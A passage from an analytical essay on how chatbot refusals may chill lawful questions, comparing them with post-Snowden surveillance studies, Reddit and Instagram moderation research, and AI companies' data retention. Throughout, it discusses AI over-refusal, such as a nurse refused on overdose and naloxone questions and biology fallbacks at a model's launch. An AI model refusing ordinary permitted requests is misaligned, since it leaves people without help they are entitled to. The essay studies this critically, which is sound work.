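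As a result, users who expect too few refusals will keep asking and learn from experience, while those who expect too many will stop asking and stay mistaken. Among the fearful users in the example, those who stopped after one request will go on believing that the service refuses a third of such requests, more than three times the true rate. If the company then cut the rate to 1%, their belief would not change. People who gave up on using Claude Fable 5 for biology at its launch may be a real example.

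The problem need not be as bad as it is in the model, where users consider only one question at a time. After one refusal, a fearful user loses 0.1 on average by trying again, but an answer would also show her that later questions were worth asking. If she thought ahead, she would try again whenever she expected to have at least three more questions on the subject. The hot stove effect should therefore be weaker for frequent users than for someone with a single question, such as one about a relative's medication.

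How users react also depends largely on what they think a refusal means. If the nurse believed the service had refused her by chance, she would send the question again, and at a refusal rate of 10% she would probably get an answer, but trying again would seem pointless if she believed she had run into a rule. She cannot tell which it was from a bare refusal, so unpredictable refusals can do lasting harm when users mistake them for the result of a rule.

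Users can also find out what a chatbot will answer without asking it themselves. A colleague may mention that it answered the same question last week, or the company may announce a change. The hot stove effect is strongest when neither happens, which is more likely with subjects people prefer not to discuss.

### How avoidance may spread

The nurse treated refusals about two other drugs as evidence about naloxone. If she had judged each drug separately, she would still have expected a naloxone question to succeed 80% of the time.

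Suppose a user treats a refusal on a related subject as some fraction of a refusal on the subject itself. In the model, one related refusal is enough to stop a fearful user from asking a question if it counts for at least 71% of a direct refusal. Two are enough if each counts for at least about 36%. Several refusals on loosely related subjects can therefore put someone off asking a question that the service has never refused.

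Generalizing like this is often sensible because classifiers do cover whole subjects. When Fable 5 launched, a student who saw two fallbacks and concluded that most biology questions would fall back was right. But users cannot see where the category ends. The nurse may have triggered the filter by asking how much of a drug would be dangerous, a phrase that has nothing to do with naloxone. She might conclude that overdoses are off limits, or drugs, or medicine in general, and the broader her guess, the more legitimate questions she will avoid asking. Brennan's critics of Alabama officials also had to guess how wide a margin would keep them safe.

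Account-wide checks like OpenAI's give users a reason to generalize even further. A user who knows about them might avoid anything that could conceivably trigger a flag, even if it doesn't resemble the original question.

Useful answers also shape what people expect on nearby subjects, which limits the damage from refusals. If the nurse also asks about dosing schedules and drug interactions and gets useful replies, those replies count in the service's favor. Avoidance will probably spread furthest among people who stop asking about the whole area at once, because they get no answers on nearby subjects to offset the refusals.

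### What if a refusal costs only a few seconds?

Many people would say that none of this matters much, because a refused user loses only a few seconds and faces no legal penalty. The model supports this view. If *c* is zero and the other values stay the same, the limit rises to 0.9, and a user with the same starting belief would stop only after 35 refusals in a row. Hardly anyone would see that many from a service that refuses a few percent of harmless requests. Chilling can therefore be common only if refusals are worse for users than they seem, or if the answers are worth less.

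The second possibility is that users stop asking without being afraid. Suppose a search engine would serve almost as well, so the chatbot's answer is worth only 0.2 more, and the effort of asking is still 0.1. With *c* at zero, the limit is now 0.5, and three refusals in a row are enough to stop the user, who loses little by using the search engine instead.

Shame is a more serious deterrent. It has a large role in Penney's theory, which holds that people conform partly to avoid others' disapproval. It is less clear that they mind a machine's disapproval. Penney cites studies in which people behaved more conventionally in front of artificial eyes. This suggests that the observer need not be real, but those eyes imitated a person, and a refusal may not. Some AI users do report feeling ashamed or afraid after a refusal. Shame probably deters people most when the question is already embarrassing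 and the refusal reads as an accusation.

Not all legal scholars require a legal penalty for a chilling effect. Youn (2013), as quoted by Penney, describes the mechanism as someone avoiding an action because of "some possible consequence", which would include a warning or a lost account. But Youn reserves the constitutional term for cases in which government action indirectly deters a speaker.

Losing an account could do a user so much harm that even a remote chance of it can outweigh the refusal itself. Suppose an account is worth as much to its owner as 500 answers, and she thinks a refused request has a 0.3% chance of getting it closed. This adds an expected loss of 1.5 answers to each refusal, enough to raise *c* from 0.5, the untroubled user's value, to 2, the fearful user's. Her decision depends on the risk she believes she faces, even if it isn't real, and the companies' published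 policies contain little information about how they enforce their rules.

Skeptics could reply that such users are to blame for their own silence. The U.S. Supreme Court took roughly this view in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), when lawyers, journalists and others said a surveillance law had made them afraid to speak freely with contacts abroad. The Court called their injuries self-inflicted because they could not show that the government was likely to intercept their conversations. *Chill* objects that nobody could have shown this, since the National Security Agency does not tell people when it listens, and that the complaint was about conversations the threat had already prevented. AI users have a similar case if they cannot find out whether a refusal counts against them, but a weaker one if the company has published a statement that it does not and they have not read it.

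The objection clearly holds for some users, for whom an occasional refusal is only a nuisance. A programmer whose chatbot refuses a request over the word "kill" can see what went wrong, feels no shame and has no reason to fear losing the account. Someone using a chatbot without logging in has no account to lose. A person who badly needs the answer will also keep trying. If *b* rises from 1 to 10 while *c* stays at 2, the limit rises from 0.3 to about 0.83.

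Someone who depends on a paid account at work, has received a warning, and has a question that would be awkward to explain may give up quickly. An occasional user with no account at stake may do the same when asking about something private, if a single refusal feels like a rebuke.

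## Do people avoid lawful topics when they think they are being watched?

Researchers have studied chilling effects most closely among people who fear surveillance rather than refusals. Much of that work concerns June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA). The documents showed that the agency was collecting internet communications on an enormous scale. Reading about terrorism stayed legal and websites did not start blocking the subject, so if people read less about it, either they were holding back or something else had changed that summer.

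### Wikipedia before and after Snowden

In the 2016 article *Chilling Effects*, Penney looked for such a change in the readership of English Wikipedia. The U.S. Department of Homeland Security has a list of keywords for monitoring social media, and Penney matched those under "terrorism" with 48 Wikipedia articles. They ranged from "Dirty bomb" and "Suicide attack" to "Pakistan" and "Pirates". The list was a practical way to select articles, and Penney did not assume that readers knew about it. Between January 2012 and August 2014, the 48 articles received over 81 million views.

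To check whether people considered these topics sensitive, Penney recruited 415 raters through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. They scored each topic from 1 to 5 on four questions, including how likely they would be to get into trouble for reading about it and whether they would avoid it if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average score for avoidance was 2.62, and the other three averages were about 2. All four were below the scale's midpoint of 3, so the typical topic caused only mild concern. Avoidance scores varied by topic, with 3.46 for improvised explosive devices and 2.07 for Nigeria.

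Penney used an interrupted time series because comparing average readership before and after June 2013 could be misleading. If views had been falling since 2012, the later months would have a lower average even if the revelations had no effect. An interrupted time series fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it. If the event made no difference, the second line should continue the first. A gap between the lines suggests a sudden change, while a different slope suggests a change in the long-term trend.

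The equation for total monthly views, *Y*, is

*Y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × (months since the start) + *β*₂ × (0 before June 2013, 1 afterwards) + *β*₃ × (months since June 2013) + error.

*β*₀ is the starting level and *β*₁ is the monthly growth before the event. *β*₂ is the sudden change at the event, and *β*₃ is the change in monthly growth. In one of Penney's analyses, views began at about 2.29 million a month and grew by about 41,000 a month until May 2013. They dropped by about 694,000, then declined by about 26,000 a month.

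The method accounts for a steady earlier trend, but it can't separate the effect of the Snowden revelations from the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time.

### Why the reported drop varies

People have described the fall in readership as 20%, nearly 30% and over 30%. The published article contains several estimates, which compare different things.

| Fall in views | What it compares |
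|---|---|
| 19% | Average monthly views of all 48 articles before and after June 2013 |
| Over 30% | Modeled drop for the 48 articles in June 2013, relative to actual views in May |
| Just under 25% | The same, without the article on Hamas |
| 26% | Modeled drop for the 30 most sensitive articles, relative to predicted views in May |
| 15% | Modeled drop for English Wikipedia as a whole |

The 20% figure rounds the first row, which Penney gives as 19.5%, although the averages in the article (2,775,709 and 2,249,095 views) work out to 19.0%. "Nearly 30 percent" appears in the announcement by the Citizen Lab, a research center in Toronto where Penney was a fellow. None of the main calculations in the published article gives exactly that result, so it may be a loose rounding or come from an earlier draft.

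Penney left out the Hamas article because two wars in Gaza had sharply raised its traffic. It had about 929,000 views in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, compared with an average of about 72,000 in the other months. Excluding it was reasonable, but doing so changed the long-term trend as well as the size of the sudden drop. With the article included, the trend did not change significantly after June 2013. Without it, growth turned into decline, which is Penney's main evidence for a lasting effect. The evidence for a sudden drop is therefore stronger than the evidence for a long-term decline.

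### Did other articles fall too?

Penney also tracked three groups of articles that should not have worried readers. Views of 34 articles on infrastructure, such as "Bridge" and "Airport", fell by about 2% in June 2013, which was not statistically significant. Views of 26 of Wikipedia's most popular articles, including "Breaking Bad" and "World War II", did not drop significantly either.

The results were less clear for the third group, which covered domestic security and included articles on the Secret Service and the Coast Guard. Traffic to all 25 articles together did not change significantly. After Penney removed two articles with unusual spikes, traffic to the other 23 fell by about 19%. Penney calls this drop insignificant in the text, but the appendix table lists a *p*-value of 0.010, which would normally count as significant. After a further correction for the tendency of one month's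 traffic to resemble the next, the drop was 7% and not significant.

English Wikipedia as a whole lost 15% of its views in June, so Penney attributes only the remaining 11 percentage points of the fall in views of the most sensitive articles to something specific to them. This subtraction is uncertain because the 15% includes views on phones, while the figures for individual articles count only desktop views. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers*, a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, notes that readers were gradually moving from desktop to mobile in these years. Some of the apparent decline may be people reading the same articles on their phones, though this should have affected the comparison articles too.

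Penney's estimates can also be used for a comparison that the paper does not make. Excluding the article on Hamas, the articles lost about 694,000 views in June. The 30 most sensitive lost about 226,000 of these, so the other 17 lost about 468,000, or roughly 22% of their views. Most of those 17 were about countries or broad subjects such as nationalism, and the raters found them less sensitive. If fear had caused most of the drop, articles on subjects like Nigeria and pirates should have lost a much smaller share of their views than those on subjects like dirty bombs, but the two groups differ by only about four percentage points.

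The later trend fits the theory better. Views of the sensitive articles had been increasing by about 26,000 a month, then began to fall by about 12,000 a month. These articles had only about 30% of the views but accounted for more than half of the change in monthly growth.

### The dispute in court

The most detailed criticism came in a lawsuit in which the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the NSA's "Upstream" surveillance on behalf of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and eight other organizations (ACLU, *Wikimedia v. NSA*). Penney gave evidence for Wikimedia without pay, and the Justice Department hired a statistician at $560 an hour to examine the analysis.

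*Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) examines the 48 articles individually. Thirty-five peaked in monthly readership before May 2013, two in May, and eleven after Snowden's revelations. Excluding the Hamas article, combined readership peaked in April. Salzberg argued that the decline had begun too early for the revelations to have caused it. Penney's model appeared to show a break in June because Penney had specified June as the break point, and when Salzberg moved it to May or April, the result was still statistically significant.

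Another possible explanation is the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, which led people to read articles on related subjects. "Ammonium nitrate", about a chemical used in explosives, had about 138,000 views that month, against an average of about 49,000 in March and May. A surge like this makes the earlier trend look steeper, and the later return to normal interest can appear in the model as a chilling effect.

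Salzberg also found that people read fewer of these articles in summer. Six of the 15 months after the revelations were summer months, compared with three of the 17 before. The keyword list dated from 2011, so it omitted newer subjects, such as the Islamic State, that readers may have moved on to.

Some of the objections are weaker than others. A shaded 95% band around a trend line usually shows how uncertain the line is, not where individual months should fall. Half of the monthly totals lay outside the bands around Penney's trend lines, but that is not necessarily a sign that something was wrong, as Salzberg thought. Surveillance could also have reduced the articles' readership in June even if readership had not peaked in May.

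Penney (2019) made that last point in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* and tested the other possible dates by leaving out one month at a time, refitting the model, and measuring the errors. The model had smaller errors with a break in June than with one in March, April or May in 46 of 48 comparisons, and the two exceptions were close. For the 23 most sensitive articles, June was best every time, even without "Jihad" and "Ammonium nitrate", the articles that Salzberg linked to the bombing.

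This is a good answer to the claim that any month would do, but a weaker one to the objection about the bombing, which may also have drawn readers to articles that stayed in the analysis, such as "Improvised explosive device". In *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, Salzberg (2019) replied that Penney's new graphs still showed views falling in May, before the revelations.

Salzberg drew attention to the four most-viewed articles, on Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan, which the raters considered among the least sensitive. Penney objected that these examples were unrepresentative. The objection is fair, but it also applies to Penney's headline figures, because these articles contribute the most views to the total.

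Salzberg and Penney also disagreed about how long any effect lasted. Salzberg found that between 2015 and 2018 views were often back to about their level before the Snowden revelations. Penney replied that the later counts included views on phones and the earlier ones did not. Salzberg then said that, after correcting for this, the later views were still at about their 2012 to 2014 level. Neither comparison shows what readership would have been without the revelations, but they make a permanent fall look less likely.

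The study gives good evidence that readership of these articles fell around June 2013 and weaker evidence that fear of surveillance was the reason. It can't show whether anyone went without the information. Wikipedia counted page views rather than people, and Penney couldn't tell whether readers had found the same material elsewhere, which is again the problem of displacement.

### Google searches

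Penney's design built on Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker's working paper, *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015). The paper used Google Trends to follow 282 search terms in eleven countries before and after the revelations. Some terms came from the same Homeland Security list, and others were popular searches that served as a rough comparison. Independent raters judged how sensitive the terms were.

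Searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the U.S. government. In the United States, the drop was mostly limited to these terms, but in other countries people also searched less for personally sensitive subjects. Penney puts the effect at 5%, citing the study's 2015 version, while Penney (2018), in *Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, cites 4% from the version published in 2017.

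This effect is much smaller than the headline figures for Wikipedia, but the two are hard to compare. Google Trends reports a term's popularity relative to all searches, rescaled from 0 to 100, rather than the number of searches. Marthews and Tucker also could not tell whether people had moved their sensitive searches to another search engine, and they had too little data to show whether the effect lasted. However, they compared terms by sensitivity, which is a strength because a general decline in Google use would not particularly affect the terms that people found risky.

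Sören Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015) found less lasting change. It examined searches on Microsoft's Bing and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity, between May 2013 and January 2014. People reacted at first, but Penney quotes Preibusch's conclusion that the new behavior "faded quickly". Preibusch acknowledged that relying on Bing might have biased the results, but the study is still a reason to doubt that one wave of news changes people's habits permanently.

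### Experiments and surveys

In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff showed some participants terms of agreement reminding them that their online activities could be monitored. Penney reports that the reminder made people less willing to express political views, especially if they thought their opinions were unpopular. The effect also depended on whether they considered surveillance justified. Because the experiment controlled what participants were told, it is better evidence of cause and effect than the Wikipedia traffic data, which can't show what readers were thinking. But it concerned opinions that other people would see, and someone who would not defend an unpopular view on Facebook might still look it up in private.

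In another experiment, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert (2013) tested whether people behaved differently when their embarrassing choices might appear online, and found little sign of a chilling effect. But participants could choose whether to accept the exposure, so those who accepted it may have been people who would have behaved conventionally anyway.

In surveys, many people say that surveillance affects what they look up, or would affect it. In a study Penney published in 2017, 78% of over 1,200 American internet users said that knowing about government surveillance would make them more careful about what they searched for. PEN America, a writers' organization, surveyed 520 American writers in October 2013 and found that 16% had avoided searches or websites on controversial subjects and another 12% had seriously considered doing so. Writers who deal with such subjects probably have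 more reason to worry than most people.

The Pew Research Center surveyed 475 adults in the winter of 2014–15. Of the 87% who had heard of the government's surveillance programs, about a third had taken at least one step to hide information from the government. These steps included changing privacy settings and speaking in person instead of online, so taking one did not always mean avoiding a topic.

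The surveys and the search data differ partly because they measure different things. A person who drops one search in a thousand is being "more careful," but that would barely change the search data. People also tend to express more concern about privacy than they act on, which researchers call the privacy paradox, so surveys that ask people whether surveillance would deter them probably overstate how often it does.

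Interviews can reveal small changes that neither method would detect. In a 2017 study by Andrea Forte and colleagues, one Wikipedia editor had avoided adding references to the page about Snowden because they thought someone might trace the edits. The editor kept contributing to Wikipedia, so their total activity might have looked much the same.

### When a company is watching

Chatbot users may worry less about intelligence agencies than about the company that runs the service. In *The Chilling Effects of Digital Dataveillance* (2022), Moritz Büchi, Noemi Festic and Michael Latzer considered "dataveillance", the continuous, automated collection and analysis of the traces people leave online, by companies as well as governments. They proposed that when people become more aware of it, they may hold back from legitimate communication, sometimes without deliberately deciding to.

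On this account, a single news story matters less than a steady sense of being watched. Any effect might be too gradual to produce a break like the one Penney looked for. But the article mainly offers a theory and a research plan, and does not establish how much people hold back. People who dislike being tracked may also put up with it because they want the service companies offer in return for their data.

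### What people tell chatbots

Chatbot users seem to discuss personal topics even when they consider their conversations sensitive. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran et al., 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Although 82% rated their conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, nearly half had discussed health with ChatGPT and over a third had discussed their finances.

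So concern about privacy does not keep most people away from whole subjects, but it may affect what they say about those subjects. Someone might ask ChatGPT about a rash but not mention a recent sexual partner, and a survey limited to topics would count this as a health conversation.

Kwesi and colleagues (2025) found this sort of selective disclosure when they interviewed 21 Americans who had used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health. Ten withheld or disguised details to protect their privacy, and the other eleven took no precautions. The sample is too small to show how common either approach is, and people willing to discuss their mental health with a researcher may be unusually open. Some participants also wrongly believed that the law protected their chats as it does conversations with a therapist. They might have shared less if they had understood the rules, so users who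 speak freely have not always made an informed choice.

Leaving out details is self-censorship, but how much it matters depends on the detail. A person loses nothing by changing a friend's name, but someone who hides a history of drug use may get advice that is wrong for them. Hiding that history could matter as much as not asking at all.

Chatbots can also encourage people to be more open. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues had people talk to an animated on-screen interviewer about their health and feelings. Those who believed a computer was controlling it reported less fear of disclosing personal information, and showed their sadness more openly, than those who believed a person was. The experiment predates today's chatbots, but with them too, people worry less about being judged when they think nobody is there.

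The nurse may have turned to a chatbot because asking a colleague how much paracetamol is dangerous could make her look incompetent or make the colleague worry about her. Asking the chatbot avoids those risks, but it may leave a written record that a conversation in the corridor would not. Whether having the chatbot leads her to ask more or fewer questions depends on which she minds more. If she minds the colleague's reaction more than the record, even a chatbot she does not fully trust could lead her to ask questions she would otherwise have kept to herself.

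### What companies keep and when they call the police

Users have some reason to fear a record of their conversations. OpenAI's August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most* describes how the company handles users who appear to be planning to harm others. Its systems send such conversations to human reviewers, who may refer a case to the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police at the time, out of respect for users' privacy.

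A nurse asking about overdoses would not meet that standard for referral. But the policy could reassure her only if she knew about it, and a headline about ChatGPT reporting people to the police might leave her more worried. The policy also makes clear that employees can read some conversations, which would matter to anyone who confides in a chatbot because it isn't a person.

In 2025, OpenAI usually removed deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. That May, a federal court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. The obligation to save new chats ended in September, but users who had deleted a chat in the meantime could not count on its being gone.

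Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would keep consumers' chats for up to five years if they allowed it to train models on them. For consumers who did not, the usual retention period remained 30 days. If its classifiers flagged a chat as violating its usage policy, Anthropic's rules at the time also let it keep the chat for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven years.

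Under this last rule, a harmless question that a classifier flags by mistake could stay on file much longer than an ordinary one. Users usually can't tell from a refusal whether this has happened.

### Fear of being watched and fear of being refused

The Wikipedia readers in Penney's study had no reason to expect a refusal, since every article remained available in full, but they may not have wanted anyone to know they had looked. The nurse has the opposite problem if she doesn't mind who sees her question but expects the chatbot to decline it.

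The fear of being refused and the fear of being recorded enter the model of the decision to ask in different places. A refusal hurts the user only if it happens, but a record exists whether or not the chatbot answers, so worry about the record is added to the effort of asking. The untroubled user asks as long as a refusal seems less than 60% likely. If being on record bothers this user 0.3 times as much as an answer would help, the limit falls to 40%. If that figure reaches 0.9, the user will not ask even when an answer is certain, so a company could not change this user's decision by eliminating refusals.

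Experience also affects the fear of being refused and the fear of being watched differently. The nurse would learn from one good answer about naloxone that the subject is allowed, but she still would not know who might read the conversation later. A private mode would not help someone who expects a refusal, unless that person was mainly afraid that a refusal might affect their account.

A refusal can also make users fear being watched, since it may be their first sign that the service is checking what people write. A nurse who is refused an answer about overdoses might then avoid the subject because she expects another refusal, because she thinks the company has marked her as a risk, or both. If researchers saw only that people asked fewer questions about overdoses after a refusal, they could not tell which reason applied.

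To learn whether people avoid a subject because they fear a record or because they expect a refusal, researchers would have to vary the two separately. For example, they could change how often a test chatbot refuses and, independently, what it tells users about keeping their conversations. If people returned to the subject once they knew that the service would delete their chats, fear of a record had probably been holding them back. If they returned only after seeing that the chatbot answered such questions, the better explanation would be that they had expected a refusal.

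## What do social media users do when they cannot tell what the rules are?

The nurse concluded from two refusals that her chatbot will not discuss overdoses, and she has no easy way to check. Researchers call a user's informal explanation of how a system works a folk theory. Social media users have been forming folk theories for much longer, because platforms hide or remove some posts and often give no reason. Researchers have asked these users what they believed and what they did as a result.

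### Guessing at a hidden feed

Some early research was on Facebook's News Feed, which shows people only some of their friends' posts. In *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]* (2015), Eslami, Rickman and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. Twenty-five did not know that Facebook hid any posts. When they missed a friend's post, they thought they had scrolled too quickly or logged in too rarely.

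The researchers then showed participants everything their friends had posted, next to what Facebook had shown them. Some had attributed the missing posts to their friends or friendships. Seven had assumed that certain friends did not post, and a few had thought a friend had left Facebook. One participant had never seen one friend's posts and "always assumed that I wasn't really that close to that person".

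Users who already knew that Facebook filtered their feeds also had theories about how it did so, and acted on them. One ignored some friends' posts to influence what Facebook would show. Others commented on their own posts, hoping to reach more people. They could not be sure that any of this worked. Eslami and colleagues point out that even a mistaken belief about an algorithm can change behavior. They cite teenagers who added product names to their posts because they thought Facebook favored commercial words.

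Two to six months later, the researchers emailed the participants again. Of the 30 who replied, 25 said they had changed how they used Facebook. Most of these had started adjusting their settings or choosing more carefully what to "like". Three used Facebook less, including one who had stopped altogether. Learning about a hidden system led most people to manage it more actively and drove few away, although the ten who did not reply may have included others who had lost interest.

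People can also form theories about a system they have never used. In *Algorithms ruin everything*, DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017) studied #RIPTwitter, a protest against a rumored change to how Twitter ordered its timeline. They saw such backlashes as a sign that users often misunderstand algorithms and want different things from them than designers do.

Folk theories can change. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, argues that users have to keep re-evaluating their theories because platforms keep changing. The nurse has stopped asking, so she never tests hers.

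### After a removal

Users have more to explain when a post is removed than when it is just missing, because somebody has judged it. West (2018), in *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned*, surveyed 519 people who had experienced moderation, asking how they thought it worked and how they had tried to get decisions reversed. West concluded that moderation should educate users instead of punishing them. But everyone surveyed had been moderated, so the survey can't show whether moderation made them post less.

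*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed Reddit users within hours of their posts being removed. For a week, the researchers' software collected recent posts from randomly chosen communities, waited three hours for moderators to act, and sent a survey to everyone whose post had been removed. About 8% of those contacted responded, which left 907 usable answers.

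Reddit did not automatically notify these people that their post had been removed, and they could still see it on their own profile, so 42% learned of the removal from the researchers. Only 13% had suspected beforehand that moderators would remove the post. Of those who described their reaction in their own words, 37% did not understand why their post was removed. One planned to stay away from the community "until I can find out exactly what the problem was".

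When researchers asked Reddit users whose posts had been removed whether they would post in the same community again, 43% thought it likely and 34% unlikely. The 34% is not an estimate of chilling, because it measures what people intended shortly after a disappointment, and some of them may have posted the same thing in another of Reddit's more than one million communities. Others had broken a rule, and a few described themselves as trolls who had expected the removal.

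People whose posts had been removed were more willing to post again if they found the rules clear or had expected the removal, and less willing if they had spent longer writing the post. These results fit the idea that confusion and surprise discourage people more than the removal itself does, but the relationships were weak. Even the best-fitting statistical model explained only about 12% of the variation in people's willingness to post again.

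Visible rules can also discourage people from posting. One participant rarely posted because every community had its own long list of rules, and wrote, "I just can't be bothered with it anymore." In the model of the decision to ask, the effort of posting put this person off, so a lower chance of removal would not have helped much.

### Acting on a theory

In *Content Moderation Folk Theories And Perceptions of Platform Spirit*, Mayworm, DeVito and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at how users explain removals and how those explanations affect their behavior. They interviewed 24 people, 21 in the United States and three in India. Most belonged to racial or ethnic minorities, and many were LGBTQ+. All of them had lost a post or an account in the previous year for reasons they disagreed with, and all had a theory about why.

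| What happened | What the user concluded | What the user did |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed a trans man's surgery photos as nudity, though its rules allowed them | The software cannot tell permitted photos from forbidden ones | Avoided posting such photos |
| Instagram removed a post about Black Lives Matter without naming a rule | Enough hostile reports will trigger an automatic removal | Stopped posting on Instagram |
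| TikTok removed videos that seemed to break no rule | TikTok favors large accounts, which mostly belong to white users | Posted far fewer videos on trans subjects |
| LinkedIn deleted posts that mentioned Black Lives Matter | LinkedIn's support for the movement is superficial | Looked into other professional networks |
| Other Facebook users harassed a woman and falsely reported her selfies | Facebook does not take a strong stand against harassment | Deactivated her account |

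The man with the surgery photos is the clearest example of a chilling effect, because he stopped posting photos that Facebook's rules explicitly allowed. The Instagram user's reasons were more mixed. She wondered whether Instagram would delete her next post, which is a fear of moderation, but she also wondered whether the company shared her values. Leaving in protest is not a chilling effect, even if it reduces posting by the same amount.

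Participants generally trusted their own theories more than the platforms' written guidelines. One saw no point in reading Instagram's guidelines because "they're just gonna update them anyways". Others had seen a platform remove something its rules allowed, so their distrust was reasonable. Publishing clearer rules will therefore not be enough to reassure such users.

Mayworm and colleagues argue that a folk theory can be valuable even if nobody can prove it, because a company can learn from it where its system is failing people. Some theories are largely right. One participant believed that Instagram's nudity rules discriminated against trans and nonbinary people. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, later overturned the removal of two fundraising posts for chest surgery and recommended that Meta clarify the policy.

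But accuracy matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to post. People whose theory of the rules is too broad will hold back posts that the platform would have left alone. The interviews can't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose people who already had a grievance and nobody checked most of their theories against the platforms' systems.

### Coded spelling

The most common response in these interviews was to keep posting but change the words, although most of the changes in the table involve posting less. Participants used slang, abbreviations and deliberate misspellings in place of terms they thought the software would detect. One misspelled the names of politicians they criticized on Twitter to avoid being flagged for harassment. Another described people disguising the word "PayPal" when they posted fundraisers on Facebook.

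Users who switch to a coded spelling of a sensitive word are still discussing the subject. A researcher who counted only posts with the usual spelling could see the number fall and wrongly conclude that people had stopped discussing it.

Disguising words still has drawbacks. The participant who described the fundraisers worried that some readers would understand the euphemisms while "others may be confused". People outside the group may be unable to find the posts. The Twitter user said having to hide the names made them feel "unsafe". Coded spelling is therefore partly a way around moderation and partly self-censorship, and how much harm it does depends on who needed to understand the original word.

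### Shadowbanning

Users also commonly use coded spelling to try to avoid shadowbanning, a penalty they can't confirm. A platform shadowbans someone by making their posts less visible without telling them. *Do Not Recommend* (Gillespie, 2022) describes how many platforms do this to material they consider not quite bad enough to remove. People can still find the post by looking for it directly, but the platform recommends it less or not at all.

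According to *Dialing it Back* (Kojah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the term "shadowbanning" seems to date from 2001, when moderators of the website Something Awful began limiting the reach of people who had joined its forums to harass others. Secrecy was useful because harassers who did not know their posts were hidden had no reason to open new accounts.

A completely hidden penalty should not chill what users post. As the Blog of the APA's *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (2025) points out, users who don't know that the platform disapproves of their behavior can't change it to avoid a penalty. But rumors of hidden penalties can chill users, even those the platform has never penalized, because any post that attracts few readers can look like evidence of a shadowban.

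Instagram's statements made the question harder to settle. The company apologized to pole dancers in 2019 after restricting hashtags they used. Its chief executive later said that "shadowbanning is not a thing", but the company subsequently admitted that it limits the visibility of some content. Cotter's *Shadowbanning is not a thing* (2021), which draws on interviews with 17 Instagram influencers and on their online discussions, calls the company's behavior "black box gaslighting". People assume that a platform understands its own algorithm, so when it denies something users have observed, the users begin to doubt themselves and outsiders take their complaints less seriously.

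Cotter's account explains why a denial may fail to reassure people, but it doesn't establish that any particular influencer was right. A post may get fewer views because Instagram demoted it or because it was dull, and the person who wrote it usually can't tell which. Beliefs about shadowbanning may also be a poor guide to who is affected. *'Sexy jail' and performative transparency* (Are, 2026) cites research in which many of those who believed they had been shadowbanned were Republican men, while other work suggests that women and marginalized groups are the main targets.

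Some users test their suspicions together, a practice University of Michigan researchers call "collaborative algorithm investigation". *Shadowbanning*, from the university's School of Information, describes it as people checking one another's suspicions and reporting what they find. If several friends can't see a post in their feeds, that is better evidence of suppression than a low view count, though it still isn't proof.

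In December 2022, Instagram announced that its Account Status feature would tell users when it had made their posts or profiles ineligible for recommendation. Carolina Are surveyed 100 people who post pole-dancing content about the feature. Respondents found that it reported violations without teaching them how to avoid the next one or giving them a useful way to object. She posts such content too and describes the research as academic activism, and pole dancers are among the users most affected, so the survey is better evidence of what went wrong for them than of how the feature works for everyone.

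In a diary study of eight creators by Kojah and colleagues, some reportedly censored themselves to avoid a mark in Account Status. People can therefore learn from a notice whether a platform has acted and still have to guess what to avoid.

### When removals teach people the rules

Some removals work as moderators intend. In the Reddit survey, 18% of those who described their reaction accepted the decision, often because they had not read the rules. One said they would stop posting images in a community "now that I know not to". That person will post less, but no legitimate posts will be lost, because the community did not allow images.

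In a larger study, Liangfei Qiu and a coauthor examined more than 99,000 posts by about 10,000 Reddit users in 40 communities, according to UF Warrington College of Business. Qiu concludes that having a post removed may help people understand what a community expects and write better posts. A ban often provokes resentment and defiance, whereas someone who has only had a post removed can apply the lesson immediately.

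This seriously challenges the assumption that moderation mainly silences people, but it doesn't rule out a chilling effect, because only people who keep posting can show improvement. If a removal taught nine users to write better posts and drove a tenth away, the average quality of later posts would rise.

The effects of removal also seem to vary too much to generalize. *Who, Why, and How*, an analysis of nearly 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit between 2021 and 2025, found that people's later behavior differed according to who moderated them, why, and how the moderator phrased it. Users probably learn most from a removal when they can work out what they did wrong. If a posted rule bans images, a user whose image is removed knows to stop posting images. A user who has to guess the reason may give up much more.

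### How a prompt differs from a post

Much of the self-censorship on social media has little to do with moderators. Tech Policy Press' *The Futility Factor* describes a Facebook study in which 55% of respondents avoided sharing any political opinion and another 24% limited what they shared. Who would see the post was one of the conditions that mattered. A chatbot prompt has no such audience, so asking about the same politics does not risk an argument with a relative. That alone should make AI users less likely to hold back.

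Chatbot users also lose less when a question is refused than social media users lose when a post is removed. A removed post may have taken half an hour to write, and the user loses the replies as well. Creators who earn money from their posts can lose income when fewer people see them. Most questions to a chatbot take seconds to type. The 34% of Reddit users who did not expect to return should therefore not be used as even a rough forecast for AI users.

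Prompts are also easy to retry. The nurse can reword her question and see the result at once, without anyone watching, unless she uses a service that counts repeated flags against the account. She also has less need for coded spelling, because she can add context in plain words and only the chatbot has to interpret her question. Disguising a word might even be risky, since a misspelled drug name could produce an answer about the wrong drug.

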